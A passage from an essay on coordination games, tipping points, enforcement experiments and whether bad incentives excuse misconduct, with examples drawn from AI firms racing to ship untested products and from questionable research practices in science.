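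A causal decision theorist would reply that when people can see each other act, or can judge each other's character beforehand, one person's conduct influences the others, and causal theory already counts that influence. A marcher's steadfastness last year may be why people trust her now. If nobody can see her choice, staying at home won't keep anyone else at home, however similar they are to her. Her own inclination to march may still be good evidence of how many others are inclined to go, and she can use it to estimate the turnout before she decides. In a stag hunt, that evidence may be enough to make marching the best choice.

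So most of what Ngo wants doesn't depend on rejecting causal decision theory. The dispute matters mainly for secret, one-off choices in a prisoner's dilemma. In such cases, it is hard to see how the head of a firm could know that a rival's decision matches hers more than two thirds of the time.

### Predictions that help to make themselves true

Rebels announce that they have won to help make it true. Someone who says that nobody can stop a technology race can do the same, perhaps without intending to. In the first section's stag hunt, each firm tests if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to test. Suppose both put the chance at 60%, but then an expert they trust announces that everyone will ship. If each lowers its estimate to 40%, both ship and the prediction comes true. Had they ignored the expert, both would have tested and earned 3 each instead of 1.

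A gloomy forecast can help make itself true only if the game has more than one equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, a profit-seeking firm ships without testing no matter what it expects its rival to do, so the forecast changes nothing. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask the firm whether it would still ship untested if it were certain that its rival would test. If it wouldn't, talk of inevitability may be part of what keeps the race going. The same goes for two countries in an AI race that would each pause if they trusted the other enough.

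Even when there are several equilibria, a forecast makes a difference only if it moves expectations past the tipping point. Suppose the firms in the table above act on a forecast instead of last year's figures. If the forecast is that 30% will test, 69% are willing to test, which is more than forecast. If the forecast is 10%, only 7% are willing, and next year's forecast would presumably be lower still.

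In a real prisoner's dilemma, fatalism can still do some harm. A firm whose owners would have given up profit to test alongside others may decide there is no point. Voters and officials who could change the payoffs with a fine may not try if they believe, as the founders of Mechanize do, that people can only delay such technologies. False optimism can do harm too, even in the stag hunt, because a firm that wrongly expects others to test will test alone, get 0, and be harder to persuade next time.

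### Experiments with committed minorities

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested whether a determined few can move a group from one equilibrium to another. They recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs, and each person typed a name for a face in a picture. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Players saw only their own pair's choices and didn't know the size of their group.

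Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then sent in confederates, who made up between 15% and 35% of a group and always used the same new name. In the five groups where confederates made up 21% or less, only 6% of the ordinary players, on average, were using the new name by the end. In the five groups where they made up 25% or more, between 72% and 100% were using it. Two matched groups differed by a single confederate, and the new name caught on only in the group with the extra one.

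A minority can succeed because people judge by a limited number of encounters. Centola and colleagues found that players chose roughly as if they remembered their last 12 partners and picked whichever name was more likely to match. If a quarter of a player's partners use the new name, the chance that more than half of her last 12 used it is about 1.4%. If 15% use it, the chance is about 0.07%. Each player who switches makes it a little more likely that others will see the new name often enough to switch too. In the researchers' model, the tipping point for a large population is 24.3%.

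Centola and colleagues stress that 25% is not a universal figure. People with longer memories would be harder to move. In the model in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2021), people meet in groups instead of pairs, and a very small minority can be enough if people have only a limited tendency to change their views. The size of the minority needed also depends on the change it wants. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), populations of language models played a similar naming game, and overturning a name that the models tended to favour took more committed agents. One population dropped a disfavoured name without any committed agents.

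This last result points to the main difficulty in applying the 25% figure to competing firms. In the experiment with people, both names paid equally well once everyone used them, so a player who had switched had no reason to switch back. In a prisoner's dilemma, where shipping always pays more than testing, a quarter of firms could test indefinitely without leading any profit-seeking rival to do the same. The confederates also followed instructions and didn't need to earn anything to stay in the game.

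In a later experiment, described in VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, the economists Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler put people in 54 groups of 20 and penalized anyone who acted differently from most of their group. At first everyone preferred option A, but preferences gradually shifted until nearly everyone preferred B and stood to gain from a switch. The players knew that preferences were shifting. In six groups, the penalties made switching to B worthwhile for most people only once 43% of the group had done so. The share choosing B never rose above 20% in any of those six.

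When the researchers lowered the threshold from 43% to 23% or 30%, by reducing the penalty or raising the benefit of B, 11 of 12 groups switched. But 10 of 12 groups also switched with the threshold still at 43% if they held a poll or received precise information about what people currently preferred. An open letter, such as the one by AI employees in 2026, can provide some of the same information.

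In six other groups, the players set the penalties themselves, and five of those groups stayed with A. People who preferred A punished those who left it, and then many who wanted B began punishing them too, because they feared what they would lose if an attempt to change failed. The groups that did change depended on leaders who kept choosing B even though they lost a lot by doing so. Incentives made a large difference, as the slogan suggests, but somebody still had to act against them first.

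### Pledges that depend on other signatures

People who would act if enough others did can avoid some of the risk of going first by signing a conditional pledge. Suppose five firms are considering a pause. Each firm that pauses loses 2, and if at least four pause, all five gain 3, even one that keeps going. Without a pledge, a firm that pauses with three others gets 3 − 2 = 1, but a firm that keeps going while the other four pause gets 3. All five would be better off if everyone paused than if nobody did, but each would be tempted to drop out.

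Now suppose the firms can sign a pledge that binds the signers only if enough firms sign, and that no firm pauses unless the pledge binds it. The table shows what one firm gets.

| Other firms that sign | All five must sign: it signs | All five must sign: it refuses | Four must sign: it signs | Four must sign: it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

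If the pledge takes effect only when all five firms sign, signing is weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than refusing and sometimes better. A firm that signs doesn't risk pausing alone. Refusing would prevent the pause altogether, so a firm can't refuse and still benefit from the others pausing. The firms don't need to trust each other or be virtuous, as long as something makes the pledge binding once all have signed.

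With a quorum of four, each firm wants the other four to sign while it stays out. It is an equilibrium for exactly four to sign, because none of them wants to withdraw and the fifth is happy to stay out. But the firms have to settle which one stays out. If they can't, and each signs at random with the same probability, the only equilibrium probability above zero is two thirds. At least four then sign only 46% of the time, and each firm gets about 0.6 on average, compared with 1 if the quorum were five.

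But requiring every signature gives each firm a veto. Suppose each firm has a 10% chance of refusing for an unrelated reason, such as a new owner who dislikes pledges. All five sign 59% of the time, while at least four sign 92% of the time. However, a selfish firm that expected each of the others to be 90% likely to sign would refuse to sign a pledge that needed only four signatures. So the lower requirement works better only if most of the firms are unwilling to benefit from the others' restraint without signing, or if they can agree on a fair way to choose the one that stays out.

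### Keeping cooperation going

Cascades can also run backwards. Suppose all 100 people in Granovetter's example are cooperating instead of rioting, and the person with threshold 50 stops for good. The person with threshold 99 now sees only 98 others cooperating, so she stops too. Then the person with threshold 98 stops, and so on down to threshold 51. One defection has halved the group, leaving only the 50 people with the lowest thresholds cooperating.

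Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, studied how real communities prevent this. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared groups, some of them centuries old, that shared pastures, fisheries, forests or irrigation canals. She thought many of their members committed to following the rules as long as most others did, so they had to know whether the others were complying.

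Monitoring often took little extra effort because the users did it in the course of their work. Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, drew lots for their starting places and then moved along one place each day, so that everyone had a turn at the best spots. A fisher would notice if someone else had taken his spot for the day. In the communities that lasted, people who broke a rule usually faced what Ostrom called graduated sanctions, with a small penalty at first and larger ones if they kept doing it.

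To stop a selfish firm from cheating to gain 1, the fine times the chance of getting caught has to be more than 1. If that chance is 10%, the fine must be above 10, but if it is 80%, the fine only has to be above 1.25, so good monitoring makes mild penalties more effective. Ostrom found that the first penalties were often even lower than this would require. They still showed the offender that people had noticed, and reassured everyone else that they weren't fools to comply. A harsh penalty for what might have been a mistake or an emergency could have made a cooperative member resentful.

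People in laboratory experiments will also pay to punish free riders, which helps to explain why such rules don't always need police to enforce them. But Ostrom's fishers could monitor one another easily because they could see each other's boats. AI developers are few enough to know one another, yet they can't easily see what their rivals are training, so they would probably have to set up monitoring deliberately.

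### Voluntary codes for AI

LaCroix and Mohseni (2020), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, modelled what happens when AI research has voluntary ethics codes that no one enforces. An earlier survey had found 84 such codes. In their model, 100 researchers work in groups of up to 20. A researcher who follows the code gives up a fraction *c* of what she has. If too few members of her group follow it, with probability *r* everyone in the group loses a fraction *m* of what they have. Researchers tend to copy whoever is doing better.

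A researcher's own choice affects whether the group succeeds only when the group is exactly one cooperator short without her. Following the code then saves her an expected loss of *rm*. She therefore gains by following it only if *rm* times the chance of being in that position is greater than the cost, *c*. Suppose at least half the group must follow the code for the group to succeed, and the expected loss from failure is half of what each member has. In a group of five, the chance that her choice decides the outcome is at most 37.5%, so following the code must cost less than about 19% of what she has. In a group of 20, the chance is at most about 18%, so the cost must be below about 9%.

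When the cost is above the limit, the only stable state is one where nobody follows the code, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Below the limit, there is usually a second stable state, where some follow the code and others free ride, much like the four firms that pause and the fifth that doesn't. But when LaCroix and Mohseni let researchers occasionally change their behavior at random, they found that a population can spend most of its time with almost nobody following the code, even when the cooperative state is stable.

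They recommend codes that ask for little at first and start in small groups that people join voluntarily. They also suggest that overstating the danger may do less harm than understating it, because researchers respond to the risk they perceive. Exaggerating might work once, but a group that relies on trust would suffer if its members discovered that someone had done it to win their cooperation.

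LaCroix and Mohseni are sceptical of replacing rules with virtue ethics. They see no reason why engineers who ignore a code telling them to be careful would obey one telling them to be virtuous, so they think the change merely moves the problem up a level. This is a good objection to writing virtue into a code and expecting results, but it is weaker when people already have the virtue. An engineer who hates hiding faults finds it easier to follow a rule against hiding them. In the model, she would have a lower *c*, and enough people like her could give the code a chance of working. The model doesn't explain where such people would come from.

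The advice to start small also depends on who suffers when cooperation fails. In the model, each group bears only the consequences of its own failure, so a careful laboratory does better than a careless one and others copy it. If a careless laboratory could cause a disaster for everyone, the careful one would pay for its precautions and suffer the disaster anyway. The whole industry would then have to cooperate, and in this model larger groups are less likely to cooperate.

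## What experiments show about incentives and cooperation

Real people give up on cooperation more slowly than the simulated researchers in LaCroix and Mohseni's model, who soon abandon a code that leaves them worse off. Economists have often had people play games in which each player earns most by letting the others contribute. The players usually start out fairly cooperative and become less so every round.

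### Why cooperation decays

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, had 44 students at the University of Zurich play a public goods game, which is roughly a prisoner's dilemma for more than two players. Each member of a group of four received 20 tokens and could keep them or put some or all into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each member, so a contributor lost 0.6 on each token she gave, while the group gained 0.6. Each member ended with 32 tokens if all four gave everything, and with 20 if nobody gave anything. A player who kept all her tokens while the other three gave everything ended with 44.

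Each student filled in a table showing how much she would give for each average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20 tokens. In each group, the researchers picked one member at random and used her table to set her real contribution, so careless answers could lose her money. The students played once and anonymously, so nobody could gain by building a reputation. A selfish player would write 0 in every row.

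Thirteen of the 44 did that. Twenty-two were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Only four of these students matched the others exactly, and most of the rest gave somewhat less than the others did. Six students roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more, and three fitted none of these patterns.

Half of these students were willing to give up money with no prospect of a return, which the slogan, in its narrow sense, fails to predict. But the same results explain why their goodwill may not last. Suppose a group of ten has three free riders, who never give anything, and seven conditional cooperators, who each give 90% of the group's average in the previous round. The average then falls by 37% every round. If it starts at 10 tokens, it is down to about 1 after five rounds. Without the free riders it would still fall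 to 5.9, because everyone gives 10% less than the previous average. If the seven matched the average exactly, the free riders alone would bring it down to 1.7. Giving falls in this example without anyone becoming greedier, because the cooperators respond to what they saw in the last round.

Fischbacher and his co-authors offered this explanation tentatively, because the students in their experiment played only once, but it fits what happens in longer games. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) cites a survey of 12 experiments in which players at first gave 40% to 60% of their tokens on average. In the last round, 73% of the 1,042 players gave nothing.

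The share of conditional cooperators seems to be about the same outside Switzerland. FORRT's *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, a record of attempts to repeat the experiment, lists one from Russia in 2009 that found a similar share but a different mix of the other types.

### When players can punish

Fehr and Gächter tested whether players could stop the decline themselves. They had 112 Zurich students play the same game for ten rounds without punishment and ten rounds with it. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what each member had given and could then pay to reduce one another's earnings. Each punishment point cut the target's earnings from that round by 10%. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30.

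Some students stayed in the same group of four, and the others joined a new random group every round. In a changing group, a selfish player wastes money by punishing, since she will probably never benefit from the other person's better behaviour. If all players were selfish and knew this about each other, nobody would fear punishment, and the option to punish would not change how much they gave. The table shows how many of their 20 tokens the students gave.

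| Average contribution | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Changing groups, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Changing groups, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fixed groups, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In one fixed group, all four members gave nothing in the last round without punishment and everything in the last round with it.

Punishment worked as an incentive to give. Players punished mainly those who gave less than the rest of the group, and the further below the average someone was, the more punishment points she received. In the fixed groups, someone who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others lost about two thirds of her earnings for the round. After being punished, players in those groups gave more in the next round 89% of the time. But when students played the rounds with punishment first, their contributions dropped as soon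 as the researchers took the option away, so ten rounds of giving under threat hadn't made them into people who would give without it.

But narrow incentives can't explain why anyone in the changing groups punished. Like the honest companies that boycott a cheat, these students gave up money to create an incentive for somebody else. Their motives weren't always admirable, though. Some players punished people who had given more than average. Possible reasons in a questionnaire afterwards included mistakes, revenge and a wish to finish ahead of the others.

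Punishment also cost money, and at first groups earned less with it than without it. Groups with fixed members earned more with punishment from the fourth round on, and about 20% more by the last round. Groups with changing members earned more with it only in the last two rounds. An industry that relied on rivals to punish each other might therefore go through a bad period before the threat of punishment became believable.

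Another result makes it harder to divide people into selfish and cooperative types. Fehr and Gächter counted a student as a free rider if she gave nothing in more than five of the ten rounds without punishment. In fixed groups, 20% of the students were free riders, compared with 53% in changing groups. The researchers recruited both sets of students in the same way from the same university, so much of the difference probably came from the situation.

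### The same game under two names

Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross (2004) had Stanford undergraduates play a prisoner's dilemma over several rounds. The payoffs were the same for everyone, but the researchers told half the students that it was the "Wall Street Game" and the other half that it was the "Community Game". In the first round, about two thirds of the Community Game players cooperated, compared with about one third of the Wall Street Game players. The name had a similar effect when the researchers ran the experiment in Hebrew with Israeli pilots. Mitchell Hamline's *Wall Street Game Teaching Note* (2024), which a law school uses for a classroom version, describes Community Game players quickly agreeing to cooperate and seldom breaking the agreement. It reports that Wall Street Game players mostly ended with fewer points, both individually and together.

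A game's name could make people care less about each other, or it could make them expect worse treatment. The evidence mostly favours the second explanation. Goerg and Rand (2025) state their finding in their title, *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game*. In a dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other makes no choice, so the first doesn't need to guess what the second will do. If the name changed how much people cared about others, it should still change the division. Bernold et al. (2023), in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects*, also cite earlier experiments in which names seemed to affect players' beliefs but not their preferences.

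Expectations can matter this much because players may care about more than money, which can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. This happens in the first section's game if a player would give up 2 to avoid the guilt of cheating a cooperative partner. A name that makes her doubt her partner can then be enough to make her defect, even though she is no greedier than before.

Talk of an inevitable race could affect firms in the same way. A new name probably wouldn't help for long if players then saw their partners defect. Stakes that start low and rise later may reassure them better. Andreoni et al. (2018) describe players who differ in how sure they must be that a partner will cooperate before they do so themselves. Andreoni and Samuelson had earlier found, and confirmed in experiments, that under some conditions such players do best together if a two-round game "starts small".

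Liberman and colleagues also asked people who knew the players to predict who would cooperate. These observers greatly underestimated the effect of the game's name, and players with a cooperative reputation were no more cooperative than the rest. The second result is awkward for defenders of virtue, because Gauthier's argument depends on honest people recognising one another. However, the observers may have been judging something other than reliability with money, since someone who is friendly in a dormitory may still play a game to win. A firm's past launches should be better evidence of how it will handle the next one.

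### Learning to expect selfishness

If expectations matter, teaching people that everyone is selfish could make them less cooperative. The economist Robert Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested this idea in a 1993 paper. When students played a prisoner's dilemma once for money, economics majors defected about 60% of the time and other students about 39%.

Selfish students may choose economics, so the researchers asked students at the beginning and end of a term whether they would, for example, return a lost envelope of cash. More students in a microeconomics class taught by a game theorist than in an astronomy class became less likely to say they would act honestly. This is better evidence than the comparison of majors because it follows the same students over time. But the students chose their own classes and only said what they would do, and some may have just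 become franker about how they would act.

Even if the course did change the students, it may not have made them greedier. Students who cooperate only when they expect others to would have a reason to defect first if a lecture led them to expect defection. Spreading the slogan could therefore make it somewhat truer, but this study is too weak to show how much.

### A fine that made parents later

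The best-known example of an incentive that backfired comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) counted how many parents picked up their children late each week. After four weeks, six randomly selected centres announced a fine of 10 shekels, then a little under $3, for each child still there ten minutes after closing time. The other four made no change. Twelve weeks later, the six dropped the fine.

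| Late pick-ups per centre each week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, with the fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 9–16, with the fine | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness more than doubled after the fine was introduced and stayed high after it ended. People usually explain this as crowding out, in which an external reward or penalty weakens an existing motive. In this account, the fine led parents to see coming late as a service they were buying rather than an imposition on a teacher's kindness.

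That could happen if the fine replaced parents' guilt about being late. Suppose the guilt feels as bad to a parent as losing 25 shekels. If a 10-shekel fine added to the guilt, being late would feel as bad as losing 35 shekels. If the fine replaced the guilt, being late would feel only as bad as losing 10, so he would be late more often. A fine that replaced the guilt would have to be above 25 shekels to deter him more than the guilt did.

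Gneezy and Rustichini concluded that their data couldn't rule out either this explanation or another that works even if all the parents are perfectly selfish. In the second explanation, parents could worry that the centre would do something drastic about lateness, such as expelling their child, because the contract didn't mention it. They learned from the small fine that the worst consequence was 10 shekels, and they still knew this after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini also mentioned that one late parent may inconvenience a teacher almost as much as five, so once some parents were late, the rest had less reason to hurry.

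They agreed that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. Later researchers described the day-care situation to people in online surveys. Even the fines they tried reduced the lateness people predicted for themselves, and the effect disappeared when the fine was removed. People may not know how they would behave, so the surveys don't refute the Haifa result, but they are a reason not to treat a result from ten day-care centres as a general law.

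Gneezy and Rustichini ran a second experiment whose result is harder to explain by what parents learned about a contract. They paid people 60 shekels to take part and gave them 50 questions from an IQ test. They offered some people an extra 0.10, 1 or 3 shekels per correct answer, and others nothing extra. The people offered 0.10 shekels did worse than every other group, including those offered nothing extra.

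Gallus, Reiff and colleagues (2022), in *Relational Incentives Theory*, try to predict when incentives backfire. In their view, the way someone offers an incentive matters more than whether it is money. Volunteers may gladly accept a gift card as thanks, but take offence if they think they are getting $12 for every half hour of help. Payment in proportion to work suits a relationship that people already see as a market exchange, but disrupts one they see as communal. If that is right, a fine on firm A for shipping untested products should do little damage to its relationship with firm B, which was already commercial. A bonus for each fault an engineer reports is more likely to backfire, because she may have been reporting faults out of loyalty to her colleagues or pride in her work.

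### Why incentives and conscience don't simply add up

The economist Samuel Bowles argues more broadly that good rules can't replace good citizens, partly because the rules affect what people care about. *Foundations of an Expanded Community of Fate*, which draws on his work, mentions research from Germany during the COVID-19 pandemic, where people who disliked being controlled were much more willing to support vaccination if it was voluntary. It also cites a study by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson (2008) as evidence that paying blood donors can reduce donations, "at least among men", but the study found a significant drop among women and none among men.

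In these examples, incentives weaken a motive, but the two can also strengthen each other. In Fehr and Gächter's changing groups, goodwill without punishment had nearly disappeared by the last round, when players gave 1.9 tokens. Purely selfish players would never have used the option to punish, so it would have achieved nothing among them. Goodwill and the option to punish together produced contributions of 12.3 tokens. A regulator's fine could work similarly among firms whose owners would test if they weren't afraid of being undercut, because they could be confident that their rivals would test too.

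The effect of an incentive therefore depends on its size, on people's existing reasons for acting, and on what they take the incentive to mean. The fine of 2 in the first section makes testing the dominant strategy if the firms care only about profit. But if some firms were already testing out of duty, a fine of 0.1 could reduce testing by making it seem acceptable to ship untested products for a small fee.

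### From students to firms

Experiments like these don't always give the same result when repeated, which matters when applying them to firms. *Best practices in replication* describes a project by Camerer and colleagues (2016), who repeated 18 economics experiments from two leading journals and succeeded with 11. One of the seven failures was a study of whether a sense of belonging to the same group helps people reach the better equilibrium in a coordination game. Group loyalty may still help, but the failure is a reason for caution about results that depend on giving strangers a new identity for an hour.

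The Zurich students earned about $20 to $30 each, but larger stakes don't seem to eliminate cooperation. List (2006), in *Friend or Foe?*, studied a television game show in which partners played something close to a prisoner's dilemma for $200 to more than $22,000. Both partners defected in nearly a quarter of 117 games. If partners chose independently and at the same rate, about half of all players defected. Contestants on the British show *Golden Balls* also cooperated surprisingly often, with an average of over $20,000 at stake. But on both shows, a player whose partner defects gets nothing either way, so she loses no money by cooperating with a defector, whereas Firm A loses 1 by testing when B ships. Contestants also have millions of people watching them.

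Losing money can do more lasting harm to a firm than to a participant in an experiment. A student who contributes all her tokens goes home with less money, but she can join the next experiment on the same terms. A firm that keeps giving up profit may lose customers, staff and investors to its rivals. Its head is also spending other people's money, and the owners can replace her with someone less scrupulous. The experiments show that many people are willing to cooperate at a loss, but they don't test whether those people would keep their positions in a competitive market.

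Chief executives are also not a random sample of students. Even if they were, a few free riders could be enough to spoil an agreement. If 30% of chief executives were free riders, as in the first Zurich experiment, there would be about a 97% chance that at least one of ten firms was run by one.

In other ways, firms may find cooperation easier. The students were anonymous and couldn't talk or sign contracts, while rival firms know each other and deal with each other for years. The higher contributions in fixed groups suggest that repeated contact helps. But punishment is harder for firms to use. Fehr and Gächter's students saw exactly what each member had given and could punish a free rider seconds later. Firm B can't easily see how carefully firm A tested its product, and competition law may prevent rivals from jointly punishing A.

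The influence of expectations and the desire to avoid being the only one who cooperates probably do carry over to firms, because the people who make firms' decisions still wonder what others will do. Customers' values can also reach firms through the market. *Foundations of an Expanded Community of Fate* cites Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2020), who studied car makers' patents and estimated that greener public values, together with more competition, would shift innovation towards cleaner cars as much as a 40% rise in fuel prices would. This effect requires buyers who hold green values and can tell a cleaner car from a dirtier one, but the car makers don't need to hold those values themselves.

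## Whether incentives excuse those who follow them

Suppose an engineer at firm A approves an untested product because she would lose her bonus if she refused. The bonus explains her decision, and anyone who knew about it could have predicted what she would do. But that doesn't settle whether she is to blame, because everything people do has some explanation, including acts we blame them for, such as burglary.

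Pressure does sometimes excuse people. Few would blame a bank clerk for handing over the money at gunpoint, but most would blame her if the robber had only threatened to scratch her car. The strength of the excuse depends on how much she would lose by refusing, compared with the harm she does by giving in. It also depends on who would bear the loss, since an engineer protecting her colleagues' jobs has a better excuse than one protecting her bonus. An engineer who could have gone to a regulator or moved to an equally good job can't say she had no choice.

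### An excuse that also covers fraud

In *No, it's not The Incentives—it's you* (2018), the neuroscientist Tal Yarkoni complains about scientists who admit that a practice is bad, blame the incentives and carry on. One such practice is p-hacking, or trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. If a researcher makes 20 independent comparisons with the usual 5% cutoff and there are no real effects, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. She could correct for the number of comparisons, but then she might have nothing to publish.

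Yarkoni's best argument is that the same excuse would also apply to fraud. The psychologist Diederik Stapel, who fabricated the data behind more than 50 publications, said he "did not withstand the pressure to score, to publish". Yarkoni has never heard a colleague accept this excuse. His colleagues assume something is wrong with Stapel, because they face the same pressure and don't invent data. Yarkoni argues that if they can resist the pressure to commit fraud, they can also resist the pressure to leave failed studies out of a paper.

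This refutes the claim that incentives excuse whatever people do under them. Incentives could still excuse some things, since the same pressure could excuse a small wrong but not a large one. A scientist who makes this narrower excuse has to say how refusing would have harmed her, and Yarkoni thinks few scientists know.

### What a scientist loses by refusing

Yarkoni guesses that cutting corners might raise a graduate student's chance of a permanent research post from 7% to 11%. Most students will leave academia anyway, and he thinks most of them can earn more elsewhere.

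Zack_M_Davis shared the essay on the forum LessWrong (*Tal Yarkoni*, 2019), where readers argued about it for more than a year. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, who had spent five years in a PhD programme, wrote the most detailed criticism. He thought it unfair to demand data when Yarkoni had none either, and said that people often make good decisions without it. He guessed that students who always resisted bad incentives would be about a tenth as likely to become professors. He had found estimates that 3% to 5% of PhD students become professors, and the table uses 4% for students who follow the incentives.

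| | Yarkoni's guess | Shah's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a post after cutting corners | 11% | 4% |
| Chance of a post after refusing | 7% | 0.4% |
| Loss from refusing, in percentage points | 4 | 3.6 |
| Share of new posts going to corner-cutters, if half of students cut corners | 61% | 91% |

The two men therefore hardly disagree about what the average student gives up. They disagree about the ratio, which affects who ends up running the laboratories much more than it affects whether a student has an excuse. But Shah also thought that following the incentives might have raised the chances of those who do become professors from 20% to 80%, and that students can't easily tell whether they are in that position. A student with good reason to think she was in it would have a much better excuse.

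There is some evidence that people who refuse suffer for it. An early-career researcher replied on Yarkoni's blog that funders praise open data in public but give it no weight when they score applications, while publications and journal rankings make up 50% to 85% of the score. The same researcher got into trouble for resisting instructions to p-hack. *A Post Mortem on the Gino Case* (2025) describes how Zoé Ziani, as a PhD student, came to doubt a prominent paper on networking and lost her department's support. She bore that loss herself, though checking the paper benefited everyone who might have relied on it.

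### Cheating the people who refuse

Yarkoni also argues that scientists who cut corners cheat those who don't, because they compete for the same jobs. Suppose, using his figures, that 100 students compete for nine posts, so each has a 9% chance if they all work honestly. If half of them cut corners and raise their chance to 11%, the honest half drop to 7%, which on average moves one post from an honest student to a corner-cutter. If the honest half then start cutting corners too, everyone is back at 9% and the research is worse, much as in the prisoner's dilemma.

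Shah replied that if nearly everyone follows a practice, someone who joins in isn't treating herself as special. He compared it to smoking cannabis where it's illegal but everybody does it and nobody enforces the law. The comparison seems weak when applied to scientists who excuse a practice by saying everyone else does it, because a cannabis smoker doesn't take a job from anyone who abstains.

Carl Shulman, a co-author of the 2013 model of racing teams, replied to Shah in Zack_M_Davis's thread. He said surveys and other data showed that most researchers in the affected fields used questionable practices but a substantial minority did not, so it was possible to have a career without them. This counts against both the excuse and the claim that rewards predict conduct. Shah asked how many researchers had avoided the practices completely, and offered his own estimate of 9%, which he admitted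 had no basis.

The surveys don't establish how common questionable research practices are. Replication Index's *The Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices in Social Psychology* (2021) contrasts a 2012 survey that found them widespread with a 2016 survey of German psychologists that found them infrequent. Both relied on self-reports, and the worst offenders may not have answered. *Our survey found 'questionable research practices' by ecologists and biologists* (2018) says its results reveal much more about incentives and institutions than about anyone's integrity. Yarkoni objects to this inference. Mad in America's *High Rates of Questionable Research Practices Found in Ecology and Evolution* reports that the scientists in that survey often cited pressure to publish, but that even those who admitted to the practices tended to use them rarely. If so, they must usually have published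 without them.

### Free to refuse, but less likely to be promoted

Another reader of Yarkoni's blog thought biologists should keep Darwin in mind. Even without corrupting honest scientists, bad incentives can favour the careers of people who are more willing to compromise. Careless firms displaced careful ones in the earlier model by the same process. With Shah's figures, corner-cutters would take 91% of the new posts even though every student was free to refuse and no student's character had changed.

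This argument strongly supports the claim that competition determines the outcome, but it doesn't excuse anyone. The people who got the posts chose to cut corners, and others in the same position chose not to. The argument also counts against the claim that rewards predict what each person will do, since selection can work only if people respond differently to the same rewards.

Shah thought imitation mattered more than this kind of selection. He estimated that only about 1% of academics deliberately put their careers ahead of science. The rest, he thought, copy what successful researchers do and pick up reasons why it is necessary. Those who sincerely believe their methods are sound have ignorance as an excuse instead. Shulman answered that by 2018 Yarkoni was criticising people who had learned how much damage the practices did and continued anyway. Many of them had tenure, so they had grants,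 speaking fees and old reputations at stake rather than their jobs.

Shah said he felt the most pressure to publish on behalf of undergraduates who needed a paper to get into graduate school. That is a better reason than his own career would be, because the students would bear the loss if he didn't publish. But it would apply every year, since a supervisor always has students who need papers.

### How much to ask of people

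Shah's main defence of the people Yarkoni blames is that nobody can resist every bad incentive at once. He thinks people should conform in most areas, even when it infuriates them, and choose a few in which to try to change things. He wasn't recommending p-hacking, and said he tried to keep it out of his own experiments. One reader agreed about most of life but made exceptions for institutions that seek the truth and for those that handle highly dangerous technologies. These exceptions seem right. An engineer can't fix everything that is wrong with her company, but if her job is to decide whether a product is safe, she should be honest about that.

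In his essay for Experimental History, Mastroianni calls blaming bad incentives "basically tautological" and compares it to "I was just following orders", which he considers an indictment rather than an excuse. He suspects that rewards overwrite people's values so easily because most people never work those values out in any detail. He wants institutions to fix bad rewards, but he expects people to learn to exploit the new ones too, so he thinks people should do the right thing without waiting for the fixes.

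His model of courage is Charles Sumner, the American senator who campaigned against slavery and resumed after a congressman nearly beat him to death in 1856. People can admire Sumner without thinking that everyone has a duty to risk as much. Most of Yarkoni's examples involve far less risk, such as sending a paper to a less prestigious journal. Yarkoni told a reader that scientists should take "some (not all)" of the responsibility. He compared them to speeding drivers, who may have good reasons but don't tell the police officer that the incentives made them do it.

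Other critics think blame does little good even when people deserve it. In *People are missing the point on Wansink*, a post about a discredited food researcher, Gelman (2018) warned that good people do a lot of bad work and that a story of heroes and villains obscures this. In *Drowning in junk science* (2025), Gelman gave more weight to career and political motives than before. In the LessWrong thread, one reader mentioned the blameless postmortem, an inquiry in which an organisation promises not to treat people as bad for admitting what they did, because otherwise they would hide the information needed to fix the system. That is a good reason for an investigator not to punish someone, but it doesn't excuse what a person chooses to do next.

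A forum member who posts as Raemon doubted that one person's refusal would achieve much. If most academics in a field faked their data, he wrote, it would be nice for one of them to stop, but it wouldn't help without a broader plan. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this a hugely important error, because a person who fakes data makes things worse whatever the others do. Mowshowitz is right about the direct effect, since replacing a faked paper with an honest one leaves readers with one fewer false result to trust. But Raemon may be right that one person stopping wouldn't change the field, if there are still too few honest researchers to reach the tipping point. His argument, like the selection argument, supports the claim about outcomes but doesn't settle the question of blame.

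Raemon later came to agree with part of Yarkoni's view after he caught himself rushing an essay to meet the deadline for an annual review whose incentives he had invented himself. He had already suggested that "the incentives are the problem" is often a useful way to think about systems and other people, but should be a warning sign when someone says it about their own behaviour.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

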